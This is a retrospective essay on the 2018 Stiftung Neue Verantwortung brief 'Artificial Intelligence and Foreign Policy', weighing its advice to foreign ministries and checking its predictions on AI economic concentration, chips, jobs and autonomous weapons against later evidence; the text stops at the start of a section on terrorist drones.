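# "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, 2018): its argument, its expectations and how they held up

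## What is the paper, and how does it argue?

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* is a 40-page policy brief about what foreign ministries should do as artificial intelligence (AI) changes economic power, security and democracy. Ben Scott, Stefan Heumann and Philippe Lorenz wrote it, and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) published it in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT. The authors were struck that AI was hardly on the foreign policy agenda. They wanted ministries to start work on it at once with the staff and diplomatic methods they already had, and to plan bigger changes for later.

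### Authors and workshop

SNV, a non-profit that has called itself interface since June 2024, turned to technology policy in the mid-2010s. Scott, Heumann and Lorenz all came from outside AI research. Scott and Heumann sat on SNV's management board in 2018. From 2010 to 2012, Scott was an innovation adviser at the US State Department, where he worked on Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's "21st Century Statecraft" agenda, which aimed to bring digital technology into diplomacy. In 2016 he coordinated the technology policy advisers of her presidential campaign. Heumann, a political scientist, had run the public affairs section of the US consulate general in Hamburg before he joined SNV. Lorenz managed an SNV project on technology and the German labour market.

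The text grew out of a workshop that SNV held in Berlin in September 2017 with Germany's foreign ministry (the Federal Foreign Office) and the foundation Stiftung Mercator, which paid for the work. Scott and colleagues list 21 participants, including four from the Foreign Office, three from Mercator and the three authors themselves. The other eleven included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI; Christoph Peylo of the engineering company Bosch; and Gregory Allen, co-author of a 2017 study of AI and national security that the chapter on weapons relies on heavily. Nobody on the list came from another German ministry or from another country's government. The authors take responsibility for the text themselves, so it is not a statement of Foreign Office policy.

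They use "AI" to mean a family of techniques (machine learning, natural language processing, inference from very large amounts of data) and, eventually, robots and programs that make decisions automatically and so take over work that only people could do before. This definition covers armed drones, warehouse robots and facial recognition cameras, which are among their opening examples. They focus on what AI could do soon, and mention the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day surpass human ability, only in passing.

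"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" was written when governments had begun to treat AI as a contest. China had just published a national AI plan, and Vladimir Putin had said that the country with an edge in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The paper cites both as signs of a heated competition for strategic advantage. The plan and the speech are evidence of what leaders believed about AI rather than what it could do, but those beliefs matter to diplomats too.

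### The comparison with the Internet

Scott and colleagues base their case for acting early on one comparison, with how foreign ministries handled the Internet. When Clinton made Internet freedom a State Department priority in a January 2010 speech, many foreign policy experts considered it a distraction from more serious matters. Very few foreign ministries employed technology experts. WikiLeaks, the Stuxnet computer worm, the Arab Spring and the Gezi Park protests in Turkey followed. Embassies had predicted little of this, and ministries scrambled to catch up. By 2018 most major capitals had a cyber unit in their foreign ministry. Scott and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern, and they want ministries to act before the shocks come.

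The authors argue by analogy between AI and the Internet, but they spend little time defending the analogy and never compare the two technologies in detail. They describe their lessons as "generic to any technology change", so much the same advice would follow for quantum computing or gene editing. AI mostly adds speed. Scott also had a stake in the comparison, since it makes the programme he worked on look farsighted. Still, he and his co-authors write that the reforms of the Internet years had mixed results and that the whole example is "not especially inspiring".

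They draw four lessons from it:

1. Spread the expertise. A small office for everything "cyber" had not been enough, and a special AI office or envoy would not be enough either, because AI cuts across economic, security and human rights work. A central team may coordinate, but the ordinary units need the knowledge themselves. A ministry that gives AI priority will also have to give other issues less.
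2. Work with outsiders. The ministry should act as a hub among companies, research institutes, civil society groups, the media and other government agencies, so that it learns quickly and does not duplicate their efforts. Earlier partnerships with technology companies and human rights organisations on Internet freedom are the model.
3. Keep revising. Bureaucracies tend to turn each new problem into fixed rules and procedures, and AI changes too fast for that.
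4. Recruit differently. The best candidates may not come up through the usual diplomatic career, and finding them is only part of the job: ministries also have to train, keep and promote them, and place them in the right divisions and embassies.

The authors propose a planning cycle from the software industry to make revision routine. A ministry gathers knowledge, defines and ranks the problems, develops and tests competing proposals, runs pilot projects, and then carries what it has learned into a new round of gathering knowledge. The authors do not apply these five steps to a real problem or say how long a round should take. The cycle would suit some diplomatic work badly, because a ministry can hardly try out a treaty for a year and then drop it, as it could with a grant programme.

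### The toolbox

The proposals that go into the cycle draw on what the authors call the toolbox, seven kinds of work that foreign ministries already do. The authors don't claim that any of these are new, but propose applying each one to AI.

| Tool | An example of its use on AI |
|---|---|
| Policy making | Decide where AI needs red lines, meaning publicly stated limits on how anyone may use it |
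| Public diplomacy (communication with the people, media and organisations of other countries) | Raise awareness abroad of the ethics of autonomous killing |
| Bilateral and multilateral engagement | Study cases of AI in use together with like-minded allies, and later align regulation |
| Action through international and treaty organisations | Build confidence in expert groups such as the one on AI weapons at the United Nations |
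| Convening and partnerships | Hold conferences on AI like the early ones on Internet freedom |
| Grant-making | Pay research organisations around the world to audit AI products that enter global markets |
| Information gathering and analysis | Have embassies report on AI markets and government programmes |

Nearly all of this treats AI as something for diplomats to talk about, fund or watch. The authors write much less about diplomats using AI. They suggest that ministries explore machine learning to sort embassy reports and find patterns in them, and they warn of bias in AI tools for development aid.

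The seven tools are also fairly mild. None of them is devoted to withholding technology from other states or stopping them from buying it. Both powers appear only later, in proposals on export controls and foreign purchases of AI companies. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung gave them more weight in its description of a follow-up project, also called *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*. It named export control, visa control and investment screening (a government's power to review, restrict or block foreign purchases of domestic companies) as tools that foreign policy officers had but did not yet apply to AI.

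### Why a "pragmatic" plan

Scott and colleagues describe a range of possible reforms from "pragmatic" to "aggressive". The most aggressive would change whom a ministry hires, how it trains and promotes them, and how it defines a diplomat's job. The authors believe this is "ultimately necessary", but they mainly sketch the pragmatic version, partly because AI was moving too fast for ministries to wait for a reorganisation. Ministries also work under political, budgetary and staffing limits, and asking more of most of them "would likely be futile in the short term". The authors also say that modifying existing practice had mostly worked best in the Internet years.

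"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" partly acknowledges a tension in its advice. It says that the lesson about spreading expertise leads to a reorganisation few ministries are prepared to undertake, and that the small reforms of the Internet years rarely matched the scale of change in society. Yet it recommends small reforms again. It even says that good use of the old tools would "probably" be enough for a leading role in the international community, which is a lot to expect from a plan it calls modest in scope. It advises planners to keep the deeper reform in mind "for the medium term", but sets no date for it and names no event that would prompt a ministry to begin.

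### Three subjects, and little about Germany

The second half of the paper covers three subjects, chosen because they are traditional core work for foreign ministries. On economics, the authors expect AI to concentrate power in a few countries and companies and to displace many workers, and they want ministries to monitor both risks. On security, they consider autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) the most urgent problem and new arms control the main task. On democracy and ethics, they expect AI to strengthen surveillance and censorship and deepen discrimination, and they want diplomats to respond with a policy based on human rights. The discussion of each subject ends with a short agenda, and the three agendas contain eleven proposals in total.

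"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" is addressed to the foreign ministry of any liberal democracy. It says surprisingly little about Germany, given where the workshop took place and who attended it. The main text has little more than a sentence on the country, about publicly funded research projects, and does not list German interests. The closest it comes is a passage on Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The authors write that Europe does not make the most advanced AI hardware and software its future industries will need, that the leading AI companies already supply it with cloud computing, and that AI may be its last chance to join the leading players. They add that governments will want partnerships between old and new industries in which the old ones do not lose most of the value to foreign technology giants. This would suit Germany's carmakers and machine builders very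 well, but the authors attribute the goal to planners "across the globe".

For advice on who in government should act, the Foreign Office could turn to Dickow and Jacob (2018), *The Global Debate on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an eight-page comment that the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) published in May. They cover less ground than Scott and colleagues. Their subjects are the use of AI in planning foreign policy and the international regulation of AI in politically sensitive areas, which they want to ensure transparency, human control and clear responsibility. But they describe how the German ministries divided the work. One handled research funding, another legal questions and a third the labour market, while several shared the international negotiations. Dickow and Jacob conclude that Germany needs stronger coordination and suggest a group of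 experts from the ministries, based in the Chancellor's Office. Scott and colleagues put the foreign ministry at the centre of their network and say little about who would settle a dispute between it and, for example, an economics ministry.

### What can be tested

The paper gives dates for very few of its expectations and probabilities for none. Its most prominent figure about the future, an AI industry worth 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) by 2030, is a Chinese government target. Dated forecasts existed at the time. Bjola (2019), in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey in which machine learning researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026.

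The remaining predictions are about directions of change. For instance, Scott and colleagues expect AI weapons to become cheap enough for terrorists, and they call early international agreements on AI "unlikely". Events can support or contradict these claims. Many other claims are qualified with "could" or "may", and some of them describe opposing effects. AI could let poorer countries skip whole stages of development, and it could also concentrate more wealth at the top of global markets. Almost any outcome would fit one or the other. One can check whether a ministry followed the paper's advice, but it is much harder to show whether the advice helped, because nobody can observe the same ministry without the reform.

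*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* was bolder than *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a report by Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018) that the London institute Chatham House published in June. The Chatham House report also looked at warfare and the economy, and added human security. It gave a horizon of 10 to 15 years and sounded much calmer. Cummings and colleagues expected AI to create wealth but probably leave the underlying structure of economic power alone. They thought truly autonomous weapons were still some distance away, whereas Scott, Heumann and Lorenz saw a future of robotic killing machines "closing fast". The Chatham House report left disinformation to later work, while the SNV paper had already made it part of its security agenda.

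### Reception

The paper seems to have attracted little attention. Its fullest presentation to a wider public was an article that summer by Ludwig Siegele, technology editor of *The Economist*, in the German foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*. Siegele had taken part in the workshop, but he does not mention this in the article. Siegele (2018), *Eine Frage der Zeit* ("A Question of Time"), opens with the same story about Clinton's speech as the paper and covers the same three subjects. It also borrows the paper's phrase "Snowden contradictions" for the gap between Western governments' support for Internet freedom and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed.

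Siegele, however, thought fears of job losses "probably exaggerated" (quoted from the English version, *Everything is AI*, in Berlin Policy Journal), while the authors expected some of AI's most disruptive effects in the labour market. He also added some of the German content the paper lacked. He argued that Germany was too small to compete alone and should work within a European strategy, with France as the obvious partner. Half a year after SNV had offered ministries a starting point for planning, he wrote that guidelines for foreign policy "still need to be written".

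Few later works cite the paper, and fewer criticize it. The Living Library, an online digest, reprinted the summary without comment under the title *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*. In 2019 Bjola, who heads a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford, spent a paragraph on the paper's call for immediate planning, its three subjects and its preference for small steps, and raised no objection. SNV continued to work on the theme in a follow-up project funded by the Foreign Office and Mercator. In that project's *Demystifying AI & AI Companies* (2019), Lorenz and Saslow returned to the idea that embassies should gather information on the AI industry.

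Bonsu and Song (2020), in *Turbulence on the Global Economy influenced by Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, come closest to disputing the paper. They restate its four lessons in the same order, then most of its tools, often in similar words. But they reject its claim, adopted from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, that nearly all human labour except that of AI specialists will lose value. They expect AI to create new jobs as well as destroy old ones, and want governments to slow the introduction of AI enough to soften the shock.

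## Was it right about economic power and jobs?

Scott and colleagues were largely right that AI would concentrate economic power, and right about which two countries would lead. They missed the importance of computing power, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, which came to decide much of the contest. Their expectations about jobs look weaker. They thought workers with low and medium skills would suffer first, but one of the clearest falls in employment so far is among young software developers.

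### A few countries and companies

The authors thought AI would probably mirror some of the "winner-take-all market dynamics" of online platforms, where the service with the most users keeps attracting more. The United States and China had "a considerable head start". A breakthrough by an already powerful company could lock in a worldwide monopoly, and countries without such companies would depend on foreign AI they had little control over. This round of technology might be Europe's last chance to join the top players.

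To show how far companies were outspending governments, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* cited the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that the technology giants had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts spending on computing infrastructure alone at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The figures are defined differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

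The table compares the main regions. Its figures for investment and models come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The American and Chinese shares of computing power come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and show where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The EU's share is an estimate from a chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), and the entry for Germany is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

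| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Notable AI models, 2025 | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 50 | 72% |
| China | $12.4 billion | 30 | about 10% |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | 2 | under 5% (EU only) |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | none | marginal |

The investment column makes China look weaker than it is because it leaves out state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private AI investment that Stanford HAI counts in China from 2013 to 2025. China's best models are also much closer to the American ones than its money or chips would suggest. In March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* was therefore right to describe two leaders when it comes to models, but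 the United States leads alone in private investment and computing power.

Europe has not used its "last chance" so far, although nobody can show that it was the last. Private AI investment there grew by 7% in 2025, compared with 160% in the United States. South Korea released more notable models than all of Europe. Google, one of the foreign companies that worried the authors, plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029, more than all private investment in German AI companies in 2025.

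"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" also expected a "brain drain" to big companies, above all in the United States and China. But Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although more of them still live there than anywhere else.

The forecast of winner-take-all markets has held up better for computing power than for AI models. No company has a monopoly on models. OpenAI, which was not among the eight technology giants the paper listed, released 19 notable models in 2025, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. But the newcomers rely on the giants' computers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company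 CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Expensive to build, cheap to use

Scott and colleagues hoped that some countries could skip stages of development, citing the example of mobile phones and the low capital cost of developing AI-powered tools. They never reconciled this hope with their warning about concentration. Both can be true if leading models are expensive to build but cheap to use.

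Building an advanced AI model has become a business for very rich companies. Companies working alone produced 87 of the notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. But most consumer AI tools are free or nearly free, and generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

Open-weight models reduce the cost of entry further. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt it. A start-up in Nairobi can now build a product on such a model without paying the high cost of training it. In 2025, open-weight release without restrictions on use was the second most common form of release for notable models, after access through the developer's own servers. Chinese models ranked first in worldwide downloads of open-source AI, according to the industry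 minister Li Lecheng in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

Still, poorer countries show little sign yet of leaping ahead. Adoption of generative AI rises strongly with income per head, and the two countries that Stanford HAI singles out for higher adoption than their income would predict, Singapore (61%) and the United Arab Emirates (54%), are both rich. The United States builds the most AI but ranks only 24th in adoption, at 28%. Cheap use also doesn't remove the dependence that "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" raised as a concern. A country that downloads a foreign model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and it may have to wait for someone abroad to publish a better one.

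### The missing chips

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" discusses data, talent and market position at length as sources of power in AI, but it does not discuss chips. It therefore leaves out Nvidia, whose chips now supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. It mentions export controls once, in a proposal on weapons.

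*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* cites, in its footnote on China's AI plan, a 2017 brief by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, which points out that China was far behind in microchips for machine learning. According to the Chinese plan itself, the country lacked high-end chips. A foreign ministry could have concluded from this evidence that whoever controlled the supply of chips would have leverage over Chinese AI.

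The US government acted on that idea in October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Europe turned out to have some power too. The Dutch company ASML, using optics from the German company Zeiss, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands restricts their sale to China. Scott and colleagues wrote that Europe did not make the most advanced AI hardware, but they overlooked the European machines used to make it.

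The controls have helped to keep China short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2025, though the range is wide. Epoch AI also notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China.

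People still disagree about whether to loosen the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the US Council on Foreign Relations, argues against it. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. A sceptic can answer that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones anyway. Both can be true, because a country can train a few excellent models and still lack the chips to run them for everyone who wants them.

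### Two wrong numbers

The 400 billion yuan that Scott and colleagues gave as China's target for 2030 has the wrong date. The plan set that target for 2025. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the targets for the core AI industry are:

- more than 150 billion yuan by 2020
- more than 400 billion yuan by 2025
- more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" therefore understated China's ambition for 2030 by more than half, although its footnote links to the translation. Siegele's article in Berlin Policy Journal repeated the mistaken date.

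The mistake exaggerates how far China has exceeded its 2030 goal. China reports a core AI industry of more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times the paper's figure for 2030. But the real plan set that figure as the goal for 2025. China still passed the actual 2030 goal by about a fifth, five years early, which is remarkable.

The 1.2 trillion yuan figure also comes from the government that set the target, and "core industry" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms have only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This suggests that much of the 1.2 trillion yuan comes from sources other than AI model sales, perhaps hardware and robots.

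The figure for South Korea, by contrast, is too high. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* describes $863 million as an annual investment over five years. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the total that the government planned to invest by 2020, which is about $173 million a year over five years. These two errors don't weaken the argument about concentration, but they make the paper a poor source for government spending and targets.

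### Which jobs?

The second expectation is that robots and software will replace low- and semi-skilled workers in manufacturing, transport and data processing. The value of nearly all labour except that of AI specialists would then fall, and most of the gains would go to the owners of capital. Poorer countries would lose factory work as a way out of poverty. More of their people would migrate, while voters in rich countries would turn to populists and oppose migration.

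The first link has not held up well as a claim about who is hit first. Generative AI is better at writing text and code than at moving objects, so it reaches office work before much manual work. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that clerical jobs were the most exposed. Clerical jobs do fit the paper's mention of data processing. But software development is not low-skilled, and Stanford HAI reports that employment there among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level.

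It is hard to say how much of that fall AI caused. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and both would hurt beginners. Overall employment data have not shown large-scale job losses. A third of the organisations in one survey expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. For nearly every type of work, employers expected larger cuts than they had already seen. Those cuts may still come, or managers may be overestimating what AI will do for them.

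The fears in "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" are more likely to come true in call centres. Studies collected by Stanford HAI found that AI raised productivity in customer support by 14% to 15%, and employers expect some of their largest cuts in service operations. But a company can use such a gain to answer more calls instead of employing fewer people, so these figures do not show that AI has already reduced call-centre employment.

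The link to manufacturing has less support. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" raised the prospect of robots displacing the low-wage workers behind the economic success of Asia and Latin America. But installations of industrial robots were flat worldwide in 2024 and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy. China accounted for 54% of the total. So rich countries do not seem to be using robots to bring factories home on any great scale, while China, the most successful low-wage manufacturer of recent decades, is itself automating. That could leave less factory work for poorer countries that hoped to take over from China, though robot counts alone cannot show whether it has.

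The gains have not all gone to capital either. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid for it. This does not help someone who has lost a job, and the estimate does not measure wages.

The claims about migration and populism are the most speculative part of the chain. Both were already prominent in European and American politics in 2018, well before generative AI. If AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show up in overall employment data, it can hardly have driven millions of people abroad or explain much of the populist vote. It might do so later, but the authors gave no date by which their prediction could be judged wrong.

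### What became of the four proposals

Scott and colleagues began their economic agenda with measurement. They complained that national studies of automation had no common standards, and they wanted governments to create some. The ILO's index now partly meets this need by applying one international classification of occupations to every country, but it measures which tasks AI could do, not how many people have lost work.

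"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" also called for global risk profiles to show where automation might bring economic turmoil, migration or unrest. The closest thing is probably the AI Preparedness Index, which the International Monetary Fund published in 2024. It scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. A low score means a country is badly placed to benefit from AI. The index does not give the probability of a crisis, which a foreign ministry would want to know.

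Governments have carried out the third proposal, criteria for restricting foreign purchases of AI companies, more fully than the others. The idea predated the paper. Creemers and colleagues had described an American debate in 2017 about wider reviews of Chinese investment in AI start-ups, and Congress expanded those reviews in 2018. An EU regulation of 2019 named AI among the technologies that governments may consider when screening foreign investments. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would make screening compulsory in every member state.

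Germany added AI to its own rules on foreign investment in May 2021. Investors from outside the EU must notify the economics ministry before they acquire 20% or more of certain AI companies, and they may not complete the purchase until it is cleared. This applies only to companies whose AI could be used for cyber-attacks, for imitating people to spread disinformation, or for surveillance. For most other companies, the ministry can intervene when the stake is 25% or more. In each case the legal test is public order or security, so the rules do less for the paper's other goal, the commercial one of keeping valuable technology at home.

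Companies have also found ways to get AI talent without buying the firm that employs it. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Both companies were American, but a foreign company could try to do the same, and rules written for takeovers may not cover it.

The last proposal was a global framework for data, with open standards that would make it harder for a few companies to accumulate market power. The EU has built something close to this for its own market. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makers of connected products such as cars and industrial machines must give users access to the data they generate. Users can pass the data on to another company, but not to the largest platforms, which the EU designates as "gatekeepers". This could help the German machine builders'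 customers and smaller suppliers.

There is still no global equivalent, and data rules would do little to reduce the concentration of computing power. A start-up with excellent industrial data would still have to rent chips, quite possibly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

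## Was it right about weapons, terrorism and cyber-attack?

Scott and colleagues were right that cheap drones would spread and that the major powers would not soon agree on limits. They were less right about who would do the most harm with drones. So far armies have done more than terrorists, and people still choose most of the targets. They also misread American policy, which has never required a person to make every decision to kill. Their gloomiest technical judgement, that nobody had a reliable defence against inputs designed to fool AI, still holds.

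### Why weapons came first

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" supported its view that autonomous weapons were the most urgent problem by citing a 2015 open letter, signed by more than three thousand AI researchers, that called for a ban on offensive ones. It argued that the people best able to judge how soon these weapons would arrive were among the most alarmed. In its view, China had no equivalent ethical approach, and Russian arms makers had announced plans for AI-powered missiles.

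From there they reasoned in steps:

1. Civilian products already contain much of the AI needed to turn a drone into a weapon, so AI weapons will be fairly cheap and will spread.
2. The strongest militaries may therefore lose their lead quickly.
3. Attackers will risk fewer lives and less money, which removes a deterrent to war.
4. Violence will become more frequent and more disruptive, bringing migration, poverty and famine.
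5. States that leave decisions to kill with people may lose ground, because people process information more slowly than machines.

The middle step of the argument is the weakest. If AI weapons are cheap for everyone, defenders can buy them too, so attacking won't necessarily get cheaper.

### Ukraine and other recent wars

Most drones in recent wars are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them by video or someone enters the coordinates before launch. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review of US policy, classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. Scott and colleagues blurred the distinction when they called the Islamic State group's modified commercial drones "early forms" of AI-powered weapons.

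"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" was right about weapons built from cheap parts. Russia and Ukraine now build small drones by the million, largely from civilian components. AI helps mostly in the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks a target, and if jamming cuts the radio link, software keeps the drone on course. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so such a drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon that the paper quotes.

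Weapons that choose their own targets are much rarer. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had killed anyone without a human decision. Even in November 2026, activists said only that armies had used such drones in "select instances", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Chatham House report of 2018, which put truly autonomous weapons still some distance away, was closer on timing.

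Military advantages have indeed faded fast. One example, though it does not depend on AI, is the use of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, so that radio jamming does not affect them. Russia began to use them widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon had its own.

The war in Ukraine largely contradicts the claim that attackers would suffer smaller losses. By Western estimates, more than a million Russians have been killed or wounded. Small drones have made it very dangerous for either army to move near the front, which hinders the side trying to advance. The claim fits long-range strikes better, since Russia can send hundreds of drones at Ukrainian cities in a night without risking any pilots.

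"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" expected wars to become more frequent, and they have. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The count doesn't show that drones caused the increase. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with tanks and infantry, before either side had nearly as many small drones as it has now.

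The last step, about states that keep people in control, is the hardest to test. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug* ("Machine on the Trigger"), cites reports that Israeli soldiers spent only 20 seconds checking each human target generated by the AI system Lavender in Gaza, often only to confirm that the person was male. Scott and colleagues had presented a choice between human decisions and fast ones, but an army can also keep a human in the process and allow so little time that the human's decision means very little.

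It is still unknown whether an army that insists on proper human decisions will lose to one that doesn't, but defence ministries are already planning for the possibility. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's framework for military AI, warns that opponents may increasingly transfer the authority to attack from people to machines.

### What American policy requires

Scott and colleagues wrote that human control over life-and-death decisions "is the law in the US". Their main source, Directive 3000.09, whose definition of an autonomous weapon they quote one page earlier, is an internal Defense Department policy and is less strict than that. The version in force in 2018, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most lethal weapons that select their own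 targets needed approval from senior officials, but the directive did not ban them.

The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, added a working group to oversee approvals and a flowchart for officials. Breaking Defense reported at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

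Congress may yet turn part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which suggests that this rule is not yet law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee that approved the bill largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

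The Pentagon is moving in that direction. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

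The mistake about American law distorted the authors' diplomatic advice. They imagined that liberal states would hold back, and they wanted a new consensus "with China, Russia and other rising AI powers". They did not consider that the United States might be one of the main obstacles to this.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Scott and colleagues wanted diplomats to intensify the early talks and turn them into a new system of arms control.

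In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text that could have been the basis for a treaty. American and Russian delegates had weakened it in the last round. According to Rohrbach, the group removed references to ethical standards and human rights, as well as the requirement that a person check AI-generated targets. It also weakened or removed guidance on applying existing law, such as when a weapon needs a new legal review after a software update.

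The review conference in November did little better. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

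The paper's call for public diplomacy looks better than this result suggests. Campaigners, the Pope and dozens of governments now treat machine killing as a moral question, much as the authors hoped. But they have not won over the countries that build the most advanced weapons, which can block a treaty under the consensus rule. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in the 1990s, but it would bind only those that joined.

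"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" also called for governments to work with companies and researchers on safeguards. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The paper offers no advice on what to do when a government objects to a company's safeguards.

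### Germany's red line and its drones

In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a reply to questions in parliament, the German government supports a ban only on fully autonomous weapons "beyond human control". It wants rules, but not a ban, for weapons with autonomous functions that remain under human control.

The defence ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, agreed with the Foreign Office, is narrower than the American one. The weapon must be intended primarily to use deadly force against people alone, and it must perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence. Read literally, the definition excludes a drone that hunts tanks by itself, even though it may kill the crew.

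Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* ("Germany leaves the door open on lethal autonomous weapons"), asks which existing or planned device would meet all these conditions. Fersen also quotes the ministry's statement that human control is not the same as human interaction. Under an approach Germany shares with France, people can control a weapon without approving each attack, by understanding and testing it and then setting its mission, target types, area and duration.

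Supporters can reasonably reply that a person cannot approve every shot in air combat or missile defence. The ministry expects more human involvement in cities than in the air or at sea. But someone who sets only the type of target has not decided whether to attack the particular person the weapon finds, and the lack of that decision was the core of the ethical objection.

Meanwhile Germany is buying loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, from the start-ups Helsing and Stark. The government calls AI-assisted weapons of this kind essential to NATO's deterrence. This is consistent with its position in Geneva, where it wants a ban only on weapons beyond human control. A treaty with such a narrow definition might not ban much that anyone plans to build.

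### Terrorists with drones

Scott and colleagues thought "perhaps the greatest threat" came from terrorist organisations. They expected AI weapons to be cheap enough for even unsophisticated groups, and gave the example of an AI-guided drone carrying a chemical payload.

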